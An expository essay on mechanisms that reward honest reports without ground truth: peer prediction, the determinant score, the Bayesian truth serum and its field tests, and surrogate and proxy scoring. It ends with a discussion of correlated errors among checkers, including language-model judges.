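Contractors 2 and 3 have nothing to do with each other, so a match between them shows only how often the two advisers' answers coincide anyway. If both always say "good", they gain a point and lose a point every time. If both are honest, they match on 68% of shared contractors and 61.5% of unrelated ones, and earn 0.065 on average. (It is a coincidence that 0.615 also came up earlier.)

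If Alice saw poor work, she expects Bob to say "bad" about this contractor with probability 38.5%, compared with about 26% for contractors in general. Saying "bad" therefore puts her 0.125 above chance. Saying "good" puts her 0.125 below chance, because Bob says "good" 74% of the time in general and she expects him to say it only 61.5% of the time here. The company doesn't need to know the 90% or the 80%, because it can get the base rate from the unrelated contractors. It does have to assume that the contractors are alike before anyone sees their work, and that each adviser follows the same rule for all of them.

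With more than two possible answers, exact matching can go wrong. Suppose the choices are "excellent", "good" and "bad", and Bob rarely says "excellent". When Alice sees excellent work, she expects him to say "good". Shnayder and colleagues (2016) addressed this with a scheme called correlated agreement, in which two answers match if they occur together more often than by chance. Alice's "excellent" and Bob's "good" would then count as a match, both on shared contractors and on unrelated ones. Honest advisers earn at least as much as they could with any other strategies, and more than if they ignored their signals. But the company must know which pairs of answers match or estimate this from many reports, and when the scheme treats two answers alike, advisers lose nothing by giving one in place of the other.

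### The determinant score

In 2020, Yuqing Kong introduced a score that doesn't require this knowledge. For a yes-or-no question, put the probabilities of the four possible pairs of answers in a two-by-two table. The determinant of the table is

P(good, good) × P(bad, bad) − P(good, bad) × P(bad, good)

For honest advisers in the example, the determinant is 0.58 × 0.10 − 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.0324. If the answers are unrelated, it is zero. Any fixed rule Alice uses to distort her answers multiplies the determinant by a number between −1 and 1. For example, saying "good" half the time after seeing poor work halves it. Squaring the determinant removes the sign, so no such distortion can increase the result. This is true whatever fixed rule Bob follows, whereas the 2005 method makes honesty best only if Bob is honest. However, an adviser who always swaps "good" and "bad" earns as much as an honest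 one.

The company can't see the probabilities, but it can estimate the squared determinant without bias. It divides four shared contractors into two pairs. A pair scores 1 if Alice and Bob both call the same contractor good and the other bad, −1 if they put the two in opposite orders, and 0 if either gives both contractors the same answer. The payment is the product of the two pairs' scores.

This payment is very noisy. Honest advisers in the example average 0.0042. They get nothing about 97% of the time, earn 1 about 1.6% of the time, and lose 1 about 1.2% of the time. An adviser who always says "good" gets exactly zero. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) raises the problem that honesty pays more on average but carries a risk of loss that always saying "good" does not. An adviser who dislikes risk may therefore reasonably say "good" every time.

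### How many tasks are enough?

*Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) establishes the minimum number of shared tasks. With three or fewer, any score that averages zero for unrelated answers and never rewards distortion must give everyone zero. For yes-or-no questions with four or five tasks, the squared determinant is the only such score, up to a constant multiple. With six tasks, other scores also meet both conditions.

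With k tasks, the expected payment is a sum of products of at most k probabilities from the table. It must be zero whenever the answers are unrelated, so the determinant must be a factor. The payment also can't be negative, because an adviser could then do better by answering at random. Since the determinant can be positive or negative, it must appear as a factor twice. Each determinant contains products of two probabilities, so the payment contains products of four and requires at least four tasks.

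*Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) extended this to longer scales. If both advisers choose among n answers, 2n tasks are necessary and sufficient, so a five-star scale needs ten tasks. If Alice gives a star rating and Bob says only yes or no, Alice's expected payment must be zero however many tasks they share.

Even with enough tasks, honest reports can earn nothing on average. In one of Kong's examples there are three answers, and an adviser who gives the third learns nothing about what the other adviser will say. An "unsure" option might behave like this. The other two answers are informative, but the determinant is still zero, and so is the average payment.

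Two methods avoid the limit, but each has a drawback. Kong's four-task rule works for scales of any length and pays honest advisers a positive amount whenever their signals are related. It deters them from relabelling answers or ignoring their signals, but not from merging answers. In a three-answer example, Alice raises her expected payment from 1/12 to 1/9 by merging two of the answers. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* lets the number of tasks vary at random. One of its scores needs fewer than three tasks on average, though a particular adviser may have to do many more.

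All these results assume that an adviser decides on each task separately, but in practice a reviewer often receives the whole batch at once. In *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, Frongillo (2026) found that honesty remains an equilibrium under the determinant score in that setting. However, if both advisers ignore the contractors and answer good, bad, good, bad down the form, they rank the two contractors in each pair the same way and score 1 every time. Honest advisers who always agree, and who see good and bad work equally often, average 1/4. The company could shuffle the list separately for each adviser, although the advisers might then alternate their answers in alphabetical order instead.

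### Rankings

Simple agreement does work for one common kind of report, a ranking. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, ask advisers to rank items and pay them for each pair of items that a peer puts in the same order. Agreement failed at the start of this section because "good" was the likely answer before anyone looked. If the items are interchangeable beforehand, neither order of a pair is more likely in advance, so an adviser who thinks contractor A is better than B should expect a peer to be more likely to agree than disagree. If each adviser orders a pair correctly 80% of the time, the honest order matches a peer's 68% of the time and the reverse order matches 32% of the time.

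The guarantee is stronger than a higher average payment. If the others are honest, an honest ranking is at least as likely as any other to earn any given amount or more, so honesty is also best for people who dislike risk. The guarantee also holds when advisers report only part of what they know, as when a reviewer has pages of notes but submits only a ranking. By contrast, Frongillo reports that the determinant score generally stops rewarding honesty when advisers have to sort finely graded impressions into a few categories.

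Chen and colleagues show that several standard models of ranking meet their conditions, including ones in which some reviewers are more accurate than others. They also tested the score on simulated rankings and a dataset of people's sushi preferences, where it was more sensitive to the quality of reports than the alternatives they tried. But the items must be interchangeable beforehand. If one contractor were famous and the rest unknown, the original problem would return, because each reviewer would expect the others to put the famous one first. Reviewers who all rank alphabetically would also agree perfectly, so honesty beats every other shared strategy only if they can't use the names or the order of the list to coordinate.

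### The cheap cue and the spot check

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) raised an objection that still applies after all these refinements. The multi-task scores don't reward advisers for all giving the same answer every time, but advisers can still base their answers on something that varies from task to task, is easy to see and has little to do with quality.

Suppose half of all contractors are good, and half have a polished website, which is unrelated to quality. Studying a contractor's work costs an adviser $3 of effort and gives the right answer 80% of the time. If Alice and Bob both study the work, their answers match on 68% of shared contractors and 50% of unrelated ones, for a score of 0.18. If both instead say "good" whenever the website is polished, they match on every shared contractor and half of the unrelated ones, for a score of 0.50. At $50 a point, checking the website pays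 $25 and studying the work pays $9. The gap is wider under the squared determinant, which pays almost eight times as much for checking the website.

Suppose the company has an engineer with time to find out whether some of the contractors are good, but not all. The company could audit a random sample of reports, pay $50 for each one that is right, and pay a flat fee for the rest. Studying a contractor's work raises an adviser's chance of being right from 50% to 80%, which adds $15 to the expected pay for an audited report. Auditing just over 20% of contractors is therefore enough to make studying worthwhile for an adviser, whatever the other advisers do.

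Using the multi-task score for the contractors that the engineer doesn't audit makes matters worse. When the other advisers are going by the website, Alice earns $25 less on each unaudited contractor if she studies the work instead. The company would have to audit more than 70% of contractors to make up for that. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown proved more generally that, for a large set of peer-scoring schemes, simple spot checks give stronger guarantees with less access to the truth.

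One reply is that spot checks work only when somebody can observe the truth. Nobody can check how a rejected contractor would have performed, or what the sea level will be in 2100. The objection is strongest where checking is possible but expensive, or where a principal accepts a trusted evaluator's judgement as the truth, as a university does when a teaching assistant regrades a few essays. In other cases, the alternative to peer scoring may be a flat fee, which did rather well in the Halloween experiment.

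The company can also neutralize a cue it knows about, for example by comparing answers only among contractors with equally polished websites. Advisers who judge by the website would then agree as often on the unrelated contractors as on the shared ones and score zero, while those who study the work would still score 0.18. In 2004, Miller and colleagues made the related suggestion of asking about each aspect separately, as restaurant guides do with food, decor and service. Neither method helps with cues that the advisers share and the company hasn't thought of, and language models trained on similar text may share many such cues.

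A third reply is that a shortcut works only if advisers settle on the same cue. If Bob studies the work, Alice earns nothing on average by looking at websites, so honest effort is still an equilibrium as long as the payments compensate for the effort. Strangers who work together only once may not find a common shortcut, but the Halloween players often found one within 20 rounds without communicating, and advisers here have a strong reason to look for one because using the website pays so much better. A company that can afford random audits should base its payments on them and use the comparison between advisers to decide which contractors need a closer look.

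## Can people's guesses about other people's answers identify honest ones?

The method of Miller and colleagues requires known base rates, and the multi-task scores require answers about many similar contractors. In 2004, Drazen Prelec of MIT introduced the Bayesian truth serum, which requires neither. Each person gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. The predictions replace the base rates that the company doesn't know.

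Write x̄ₖ for the share of people who choose answer k, and ȳₖ for the typical prediction of that share. "Typical" here means the geometric mean: multiply the n predictions together and take the nth root. Someone who chooses answer k and predicts the shares y₁, y₂ and so on earns

ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

The first part, the information score, rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Suppose 40% of people say "yes", and the typical predictions were 25% for "yes" and 75% for "no". Then "yes" gets ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47 and "no" gets ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22, so "yes" scores higher even though fewer people chose it.

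The second part, the prediction score, is a logarithmic score with the group's answers as the outcome. It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. Someone who predicted 25% for "yes" in this example loses 0.054. Prelec's formula can give the two parts different weights. With equal weights, as here, everyone's scores add up to zero, so the group can't raise its total score by colluding. Answering without looking can still be an equilibrium, however.

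### Why honest people expect to beat the predictions

Suppose the company asks several hundred engineers about one contractor they have all worked with. As before, 90% of contractors are good and an engineer's impression is right 80% of the time. The engineers know these rates, but the company doesn't.

Alice saw poor work, so she expects 38.5% of the others to say "bad". An engineer who saw good work expects only 21.6% to say so. Alice knows that the group contains both kinds of engineer, so she expects their average prediction to fall between the two, at about 28%. She therefore expects "bad" to be more common than the group predicts. Likewise, an engineer who saw good work expects 78.4% of the others to say "good", but expects the average prediction to be about 75%.

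If everyone is honest, the information scores are:

| Answer | If the contractor is good | If the contractor is bad |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 0.07 | −1.17 |
| "Bad" | −0.19 | 0.85 |

Alice still thinks there is a 69% chance that the contractor is good, but she expects to score 0.13 for saying "bad" and −0.31 for saying "good". If she had been paid for agreeing with others, she would have said "good" instead.

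Her expected loss from lying is one Kullback–Leibler divergence minus another. The first is between her belief about the contractor and the belief that her false answer would imply. The second is between the corresponding beliefs about one other engineer's answer. Here the loss is 0.513 − 0.073 = 0.440. If the engineers' impressions are independent once the contractor's quality is fixed, the second divergence can't exceed the first, because another engineer's answer is only a noisy clue to that quality.

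The argument also needs the common prior. Suppose Alice expects 38.5% of her colleagues to answer "bad", but thinks they are gloomy and will typically predict 50%. She then expects "good" to be the surprisingly common answer, so she expects a higher score for saying "good" about a contractor whose work was poor.

### Why the size of the group matters

This scheme uses the group's own answers and predictions as the label, so a respondent could influence it. Suppose Alice answers "yes" in a group of five and expects 40% of the group to do the same. If she predicts 30% instead, her prediction score falls by about 0.02, but she also pulls down the group's typical prediction, which raises her answer score by about 0.06. In a group of 1,000, that gain shrinks to 0.0003 while the loss stays the same, so she does better to predict honestly.

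Prelec's formula for finite groups prevents this by leaving the respondent's own reports out of the averages, but it can still fail in small groups. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014), a corrected version of a 2012 conference paper, gives an example with three people, who can be thought of as customers rating a product. There is a 70% chance that the product is the kind 80% of customers like, and a 30% chance that it is the kind only 10% like. A customer who liked it expects each of the others to have liked it with probability 0.764.

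Once the formula leaves out the customer being scored and one other, a single answer remains. To avoid taking the logarithm of zero, the formula sets the share who liked the product to two thirds if that remaining customer liked it and one third if not. Both are below the predicted 76.4%, so "liked it" always appears less common than predicted. An honest customer who liked the product expects a total score of −0.450, while one who falsely claims to have disliked it expects 0.298. In a very large group with the same beliefs, the expected scores are 0.191 for honesty and −0.243 for the lie. The number of people needed for honesty to score higher depends on the beliefs they share, which the company doesn't know.

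The version for small groups asks the same two questions but uses them differently. To score Alice:

1. Take Bob's prediction of the share who liked the product.
2. Move it up if Alice says she liked the product, and down by the same amount if she says she didn't. The size of the move is the distance from Bob's prediction to 0 or 1, whichever is closer.
3. Score the adjusted prediction against Carol's answer, using a quadratic rule like Brier's.
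4. Score Alice's own prediction against Carol's answer in the same way, and add the two.

Suppose Alice and Carol liked the product and Bob didn't. Bob predicts 0.339. Alice's answer raises this to 0.678, which earns her 0.896 when Carol says she liked it. Alice's own prediction of 0.764 earns 0.944. Had she claimed to dislike the product, her answer would have lowered Bob's prediction to zero and earned nothing. Averaged over what Bob and Carol might have experienced, an honest answer earns Alice 0.79 and a dishonest one earns 0.66.

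The method works because Bob's prediction reflects his experience but not Alice's. If Alice knew what Bob had experienced, a good experience of her own would put her belief about Carol above his prediction, and a bad one would put it below. An honest answer therefore moves the prediction towards her belief, while a lie moves it the same distance away. Honesty always gives the smaller expected penalty because the quadratic penalty, unlike the logarithmic one, depends only on the prediction's distance from her belief.

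Witkowski and Parkes prove that honesty is an equilibrium for any group of three or more people who share a prior, whatever that prior is. Scores always lie between 0 and 2, whereas in the original a single prediction of 0% or 100% can lower a score without limit. Alice's reports don't affect the label she is scored against, as long as Bob and Carol report without seeing them. The proof covers only yes-or-no answers, but *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2013) gives a version for questions with more than two possible answers.

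### Asking psychologists about misconduct

In 2012, Prelec and two colleagues published a test of the original serum on questions that people have good reason to answer falsely. They emailed 5,964 academic psychologists at major U.S. universities to ask whether they had ever engaged in each of ten questionable research practices. The 2,155 who responded also estimated how many other psychologists had engaged in each practice, and how many of those would admit it. Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers paid by donating to a charity each respondent chose. They told one randomly selected group that the size of the donation would depend on how truthful their answers were, as judged by the serum. They told the control group only that they would donate.

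| Practice | Admitted, control group | Admitted, serum group |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Reporting only the studies that "worked" | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Leaving out some of a study's conditions | 27.7% | 27.4% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

Only the first two differences were significant after the researchers corrected for ten comparisons. Across the nine practices other than falsification, the average admission rate rose from 33.0% to 36.6%. The relative increase tended to be larger for practices that respondents found harder to defend, as one would expect if the serum reduced lying. That pattern weakened when the researchers excluded falsification, which very few people admitted.

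It is reasonable to treat more admissions as a sign of more honesty here, since few people would confess to fraud they hadn't committed. But the score doesn't reward confession itself. If 1.7% of people admit to falsifying data and the typical prediction was 5%, a person who confesses gets ln(0.017/0.05) = −1.08. A respondent who understood the formula would confess only if they expected more people to confess than their colleagues predicted.

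The researchers couldn't separate the effect of the payment from the effect of asking for the truth, because only the serum group heard that truthfulness mattered. They also used psychologists' admissions and their guesses about colleagues to estimate that about 9% of psychologists had falsified data. That estimate depends heavily on the guesses, which may be inaccurate even when people are rewarded for guessing honestly.

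### Asking neighbours about each other's businesses

In *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022) used the small-group version in Amravati, India. They placed 1,345 owners of very small businesses in groups of about five neighbours and asked them to rank one another, including by who would gain most from a $100 grant. They then gave grants to a randomly chosen third of the owners. The average grant increased monthly profits by 9.4% of its value. The neighbours' rankings helped predict who would gain more, with estimates of between 24% and 30% for owners ranked in the top third.

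Hussam and colleagues told half of the groups that some of their rankings would help decide who got a grant. The researchers reported in a November 2020 draft that this reduced the correlation between rankings and actual outcomes by 30% to 34%, as people distorted their rankings to favour themselves, their families and their friends.

Some groups, also chosen at random, received payments based on the small-group serum. The surveyors told them that honest people would earn about 100 rupees more on average, roughly two thirds of a day's wage. In a January 2020 draft, Hussam and colleagues measured accuracy as the number of percentiles a person's actual position rose for each percentile they rose in their neighbours' ranking. When grants were at stake, payment raised this measure by 0.14, more than doubling it. The standard error was 0.07, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from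 almost zero to twice the estimate. In the later draft, the researchers say only that payments "substantially" improved reports about others. Payments also reduced favouritism towards family and close friends, but did little to make people's reports about themselves more accurate.

The researchers tested the payments only on rankings of income, profits and assets, which they could compare with each owner's answers in an earlier survey. They did not test the payments on the ranking of who would gain most from a grant, which matters most for deciding who should get one.

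Masetto and Ubfal's *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs* (2023) re-analysed the data and reproduced the main findings, apart from a coding error that affected one table. Hussam and colleagues published a correction, and ordinary survey data alone now looks like a better guide for lenders than neighbours' answers alone, though using both is still best. Owners in the top third by survey data alone had an estimated monthly return of 25.8% in profits, compared with 37.8% for those in the top third by both sources. The replication used the original data, so it doesn't show whether the payments would work again somewhere else.

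### Do people respond to the formula or to the promise?

Neither study gives much reason to think that respondents understood how the serum worked. The psychologists got a link to Prelec's article but no details of the scoring. In Amravati, where Hussam and colleagues describe most respondents as "largely innumerate", surveyors said only that telling the truth would pay best.

An earlier field experiment by two of the same researchers, *Paying for the Truth* (Roth and Rigol, 2016), offers some defence of this approach. In a similar population, they compared the unexplained serum with a simple payment for accuracy that surveyors explained in full. Reports were about as accurate under the serum as under the simple payment, and more accurate under either than with no payment. Roth and Rigol also estimated what respondents believed about one another and found that honesty did maximize their expected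 pay. The surveyors' promise was therefore true, and people who took part repeatedly could have learned that.

These results don't show that the formula caused the improvement in accuracy. A third group could have heard the same promise and then received payments unrelated to the serum. If its members had been just as accurate, the promise alone would have been enough. In the Amravati comparison, only the paid groups also had to predict how their neighbours would answer, by dividing 20 orange coins among the possible ranks. Thinking about other people's opinions may have improved these groups' own rankings even without the money.

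Explaining the formula might not help. *Belief Elicitation*, by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, studied a different scoring rule that was also designed to reward honesty. The researchers gave participants a probability and asked them to report it. When participants had transparent information about the incentives, more than 40% of reports were wrong. Lehmann (2024) reviews the many successors to Prelec's method and suggests that simple, intuitive schemes may be easier to test and apply.

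A promise may be enough to get honest answers from a shopkeeper who takes part once for a modest sum. But a consulting firm that expects to sell hundreds of reports has good reason to study the formula, and will notice if the common prior assumption fails and a lie pays better. A company can therefore learn little from the Amravati evidence about how its professional advisers would behave.

### Choosing the surprisingly popular answer

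The same two questions can also help a principal decide which answer is right. Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed in *Nature* in 2017 that the principal choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if most people gave a different one.

Suppose a survey asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly think it is, because it is the state's largest city. Suppose 90% of people would say "yes" if it were the capital, and 60% would say "yes" if it were not. Anyone who knows those two figures but is unsure of the answer will predict that between 60% and 90% of people say "yes". The capital is Harrisburg, so 60% say "yes", fewer than predicted. That makes "no" surprisingly popular, and it is correct, although a majority vote would have chosen "yes".

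The researchers tested the method on questions about state capitals, general knowledge, medical images of skin and the prices of artworks. It made about 21% fewer errors than majority voting. The project's website, MIT's *Bayesian truth serum*, also lists chess and political forecasting as applications.

The method relies on people having a good idea of how others would answer. If 15% of people believe a false rumour and the average prediction is that 10% do, the method will choose the rumour. The question must also have a factual answer. The payment scheme can reward honest opinions about whether an essay is good, but if the question is purely one of taste, a surprisingly popular opinion is just one that more people hold than predicted.

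Choosing an answer this way gives people no reason to be honest and may give some a reason to lie. In a group of five, someone who wants "yes" to win can lower their prediction of the share answering "yes" from 50% to zero, which lowers the average prediction by ten percentage points and may change the result. Paying for accurate predictions discourages this only if the person values the payment more than getting the result they want.

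## Can an unreliable label be corrected so that scores come out right on average?

A company may know from past audits how often its tests go wrong. Suppose its hidden tests fail 20% of the migrations that really succeeded and pass 10% of those that really failed. If the company scored forecasts directly against the tests, an adviser who believes a migration has a 0.7 chance of success would instead report its chance of passing, which is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59.

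*Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2023) shows how the company can keep asking about the migration itself and adjust the payment so that the label's errors cancel out on average.

### The corrected score

Let e₁ be the probability that the label is 0 when the truth is 1, and e₀ the probability that it is 1 when the truth is 0. Here e₁ = 0.2 and e₀ = 0.1. Take any proper score S(q, y). The corrected score R for a report q is

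R(q, 1) = [(1 − e₀) S(q, 1) − e₁ S(q, 0)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) if the label is 1

R(q, 0) = [(1 − e₁) S(q, 0) − e₀ S(q, 1)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) if the label is 0

A forecast of 0.7 has a Brier score of −0.09 if the migration succeeds and −0.49 if it fails. Putting these into the formulas gives corrected scores of 0.024 for a pass and −0.547 for a fail.

| What really happened | Average corrected score | Score against the truth |
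|---|---|---|
| Success (80% pass) | 0.8 × 0.024 − 0.2 × 0.547 | −0.09 |
| Failure (10% pass) | 0.1 × 0.024 − 0.9 × 0.547 | −0.49 |

A score of 0.024 is higher than a perfect forecast could get when scored against the truth. The excess makes up for the times when the tests fail a good migration.

To see why this always works, suppose the truth is 1. The average corrected score is (1 − e₁) R(q, 1) + e₁ R(q, 0). The terms containing S(q, 0) are −(1 − e₁)e₁ and +e₁(1 − e₁), which cancel. What remains is

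S(q, 1) × [(1 − e₁)(1 − e₀) − e₁e₀] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) = S(q, 1)

because the expression in square brackets multiplies out to 1 − e₀ − e₁. The same steps give S(q, 0) when the truth is 0. Since the averages match in both cases, they match for any belief about which case holds, and honesty is best for the same reason as when the company sees the outcome. Liu and colleagues adapted the formula from machine learning, where researchers use it to train models on mislabelled data.

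Among migrations with the same true outcome, the label's errors must be unrelated to what the adviser knows. An adviser who knows that the tests miss a fault this contractor often leaves behind can predict the error and use it to raise their score. The error rates used in the correction must also be right. If the company wrongly believes that the tests fail only 10% of good migrations, the adviser who believes 0.7 gets the best expected score by reporting (0.59 − 0.1) / 0.8, or about 0.61.

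### The cost is noise

The correction moves the two possible payments further apart. For a forecast of 0.7, the ordinary Brier scores differ by 0.40 and the corrected ones by 0.57. In general, the correction divides the gap by 1 − e₀ − e₁, so the variance of the payment is

P(label = 1) × P(label = 0) × [S(q, 1) − S(q, 0)]² / (1 − e₀ − e₁)²

Suppose the tests were wrong 45% of the time in both directions. The corrected scores for a forecast of 0.7 would then be 1.71 for a pass and −2.29 for a fail. They would still average −0.09 for a successful migration, but an adviser's average over a few forecasts would depend mostly on luck. If every forecast were 0.7 and every migration succeeded, the company would need about 2,500 forecasts to reduce the typical error in the average to 0.04, the expected loss in score from misreporting by 0.2. At the original error rates, it would need about 33.

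When e₀ + e₁ equals 1, good and bad migrations pass equally often, so the test result gives no information about whether a migration is good, and the formula divides by zero. When the sum is greater than 1, bad migrations pass more often than good ones. The result is then informative again, and the correction works.

### Finding the error rates without the truth

If the company doesn't know the error rates, it can estimate them from the advisers' own forecasts. This takes many similar migrations, with at least three advisers forecasting each. To score Alice, the company:

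1. Turns every other adviser's forecast into a "yes" or "no" at random, so that a forecast of 0.7 becomes "yes" with probability 0.7.
2. Picks one of these answers about the same migration as Alice's label.
3. Estimates how often such labels are wrong from how often the other advisers' answers coincide.
4. Applies the corrected score.

Alice's report affects neither her label nor its estimated error rates.

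The third step sounds impossible, but it needs only some algebra. Let p be the share of migrations that succeed, u = 1 − e₁ the chance of a "yes" after a success, and v = e₀ the chance of a "yes" after a failure. The company can measure how often one answer is "yes" (α), how often two answers about the same migration are both "yes" (β), and how often three are (γ). With many advisers,

α = pu + (1 − p)v

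β = pu² + (1 − p)v²

γ = pu³ + (1 − p)v³

The squares and cubes appear because the answers are independent once the outcome is fixed. Suppose the company measures α = 0.52, β = 0.388 and γ = 0.3076. Solving the equations gives

u + v = (γ − αβ) / (β − α²) = 0.9

uv = (αγ − β²) / (β − α²) = 0.08

The two numbers with this sum and product are 0.8 and 0.1. If u is 0.8 and v is 0.1, the error rates are 0.2 and 0.1, as before, and 60% of migrations succeed.

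But u could also be 0.1 and v 0.8. In that case only 40% of migrations succeed, and the advisers usually say the opposite of the truth. Both possibilities produce exactly the same reports, so no amount of data can separate them. Comparing four or more answers doesn't help, because those frequencies follow from the first three. To tell the two possibilities apart, the company has to know whether more than half of migrations succeed. Knowing that is enough, unless the share is exactly half.

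An adviser who distorts forecasts by a fixed rule only changes the error rates of the labels used to score others, and the company estimates those rates anyway. So with enough advisers and tasks, honesty is Alice's best fixed rule whatever fixed rules the others follow, provided their reports still contain some information. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, an earlier version of the work, point out that the equations also reveal when advisers agree without providing information. If everyone always says "yes", the estimated error rates add up to 1, and everyone gets zero. Honest advisers earn more than zero if the company adds 1 to the Brier score.

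Questions with more than two answers need more data. With three possible outcomes, there are eight unknowns and six solutions, and the company must know which outcome is most common and which is least. The method can also score opinions about whether an essay is well written, but only if the essay's quality is the only reason readers agree.

Surrogate scoring suits forecasts of whether published studies would replicate, since nobody will repeat most of them. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a project that scored such forecasts this way and planned to give more weight to forecasters with better scores.

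### Scoring against the crowd's probability

*Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) proposes a simpler method that works on a single question. It scores a forecast q against a proxy t, which is itself a probability, using 1 − (q − t)². The expected value of the penalty, (q − t)², is the squared distance between q and the average of t, plus the variance of t, which the adviser can't change. Reporting the true probability is therefore best if and only if the proxy is unbiased, meaning that its average equals that probability.

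The proxy they tested is the crowd's mean forecast m, pushed towards 0 or 1:

t = m² / [m² + (1 − m)²]

The adjustment moves the mean forecast further from 0.5, for example from 0.7 to 0.84, because each forecaster has only part of the evidence. Suppose a coin lands on one side 80% of the time, and that side is equally likely to be heads or tails. Two people each flip it once in private, see heads, and forecast a 0.68 chance of heads on the next flip. Together they have seen two heads, which justifies a forecast of 0.76. If both had watched the same flip, 0.68 would have been right. The correct adjustment therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, which the principal has to judge or estimate from earlier questions.

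Surrogate scoring corrects a biased label, while proxy scoring requires a label that is already unbiased. Witkowski and colleagues acknowledge that any such proxy will be slightly biased, but they think forecasters are unlikely to know in which direction.

### Tests on real forecasts

Witkowski and colleagues tested their proxy on 426 forecasters and 98 questions from the Good Judgment Project, which produced geopolitical forecasts for the U.S. intelligence community. They took pairs of forecasters who had answered many of the same questions and checked how well they could pick the better one using either proxy scores or scores based on actual outcomes. With 30 questions, the estimated probability of picking the better forecaster was 0.73 using proxy scores and 0.82 using outcome scores. With four questions or fewer, proxy scores did slightly better, probably because the proxy is less noisy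 than the outcomes.

Liu and colleagues compared surrogate scores with the proxy score, correlated agreement, the determinant score and another peer-scoring method, the peer truth serum, on 14 datasets. Four datasets came from the Good Judgment Project, three from a later tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, and seven from the MIT tests of the surprisingly popular answer. Surrogate scores had a correlation above 0.8 with true accuracy in nine datasets, whether the researchers measured accuracy by the Brier score, the logarithmic score or a score based on rankings. No other method had a correlation that high in as many datasets. Of the forecasters whom the surrogate Brier score placed in the top 10%, 40% were actually in the top 10%, four times as many as expected by chance.

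The advantage shrank when the researchers kept only four or five forecasts per question. Surrogate scores were still the only ones with a correlation above 0.5 in more than half of the datasets, but the proxy score reached 0.8 more often under the Brier and logarithmic scores. A principal with a handful of advisers may therefore do better with the simpler proxy score. Because these tests used existing forecasts, they show how well the scores measure accuracy, but not whether people would be more honest if a surrogate score determined their pay.

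Surrogate scores also understated forecasters' true penalties by around 20%, making forecasters look better than they were. Multiplying every score by a constant would fix the average without changing anyone's incentives. However, the error rates Liu and Chen estimated for the MIT datasets suggest a more serious problem. The table shows these rates for four of the seven datasets.

| Questions | True e₁ and e₀ | Estimated e₁ and e₀ |
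|---|---|---|
| State capitals (second group) | 0.45, 0.22 | 0.45, 0.22 |
| General knowledge | 0.49, 0.45 | 0.35, 0.31 |
| Skin images | 0.29, 0.43 | 0.13, 0.29 |
| Art prices (first group) | 0.26, 0.67 | 0.23, 0.59 |

The method did well on art prices, where it detected that people were usually wrong when the truth was 0. It did badly on general knowledge. The true error rates there add up to 0.94, so the answers were almost useless as labels, but its estimates add up to only 0.66. Shared misconceptions would produce this pattern, because people who make the same mistake agree.

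### When every source makes the same mistake

The three equations identify whatever hidden yes-or-no fact best explains the advisers' agreement, which may not be the truth. Suppose the advisers all judge migrations from the same dashboard. The dashboard looks good for 60% of migrations, but one in twelve of those has a security hole that it doesn't show. The advisers say "yes" 80% of the time when the dashboard looks good and 10% of the time when it looks bad. The company measures 0.52, 0.388 and 0.3076, as before, and again concludes that e₀ is 0.1, when it is actually about 0.18.

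Suppose Alice finds a hole behind a good-looking dashboard and honestly reports a 5% chance of success. The correction scores her as if the migration had succeeded, so she averages −0.90. She would have averaged −0.0025 by reporting 95%. More advisers and more migrations would only make the company more confident in the wrong error rates. Leaving Alice's own report out of her label doesn't help either. Della Penna lists correlation between peers among the problems that remain when reports are separated from labels.

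Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers both accept a false claim. If they do so at rates a and b, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate of false agreement is

ab + ρ √[a(1 − a) b(1 − b)]

Two checkers who each accept 10% of false claims will both accept 1% of them if their errors are independent, but 3.7% if their errors have a correlation of 0.3.

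Language models often share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models acting as judges overrate less accurate models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge. Choosing models from different families helps only to a limited extent. Gorbett and colleagues tested such pairings using two methods of reading judgements from models' internal activity. Pairing across families reduced false agreement from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method and raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with the other, although the correlation between errors fell with both.

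Some shared errors can be detected without knowing which claims are true. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", and ask models about each separately. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. In tests on 15 models, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their written answers were false, and contradictions alone could prove that at least 11% were false. This check can't detect models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. The advisers with the dashboard would pass it, since they would say both that the migration succeeded and that it didn't fail.

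### Sensors that share an error unequally

A shared error can be detected if it affects some sources more than others. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (Song, Rolandi and colleagues, 2026) studies this in carbon markets, which pay landowners for carbon stored in soil. The buyer can't check the amount independently and relies on models that estimate it from the light the soil reflects. Most of these models give higher estimates for drier soil, so a landowner can dry the site before the measurement and get paid for carbon that isn't there, even when the models' estimates are reported accurately.

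Song and colleagues write model i's reading as

Yᵢ = θ + αᵢs + noise

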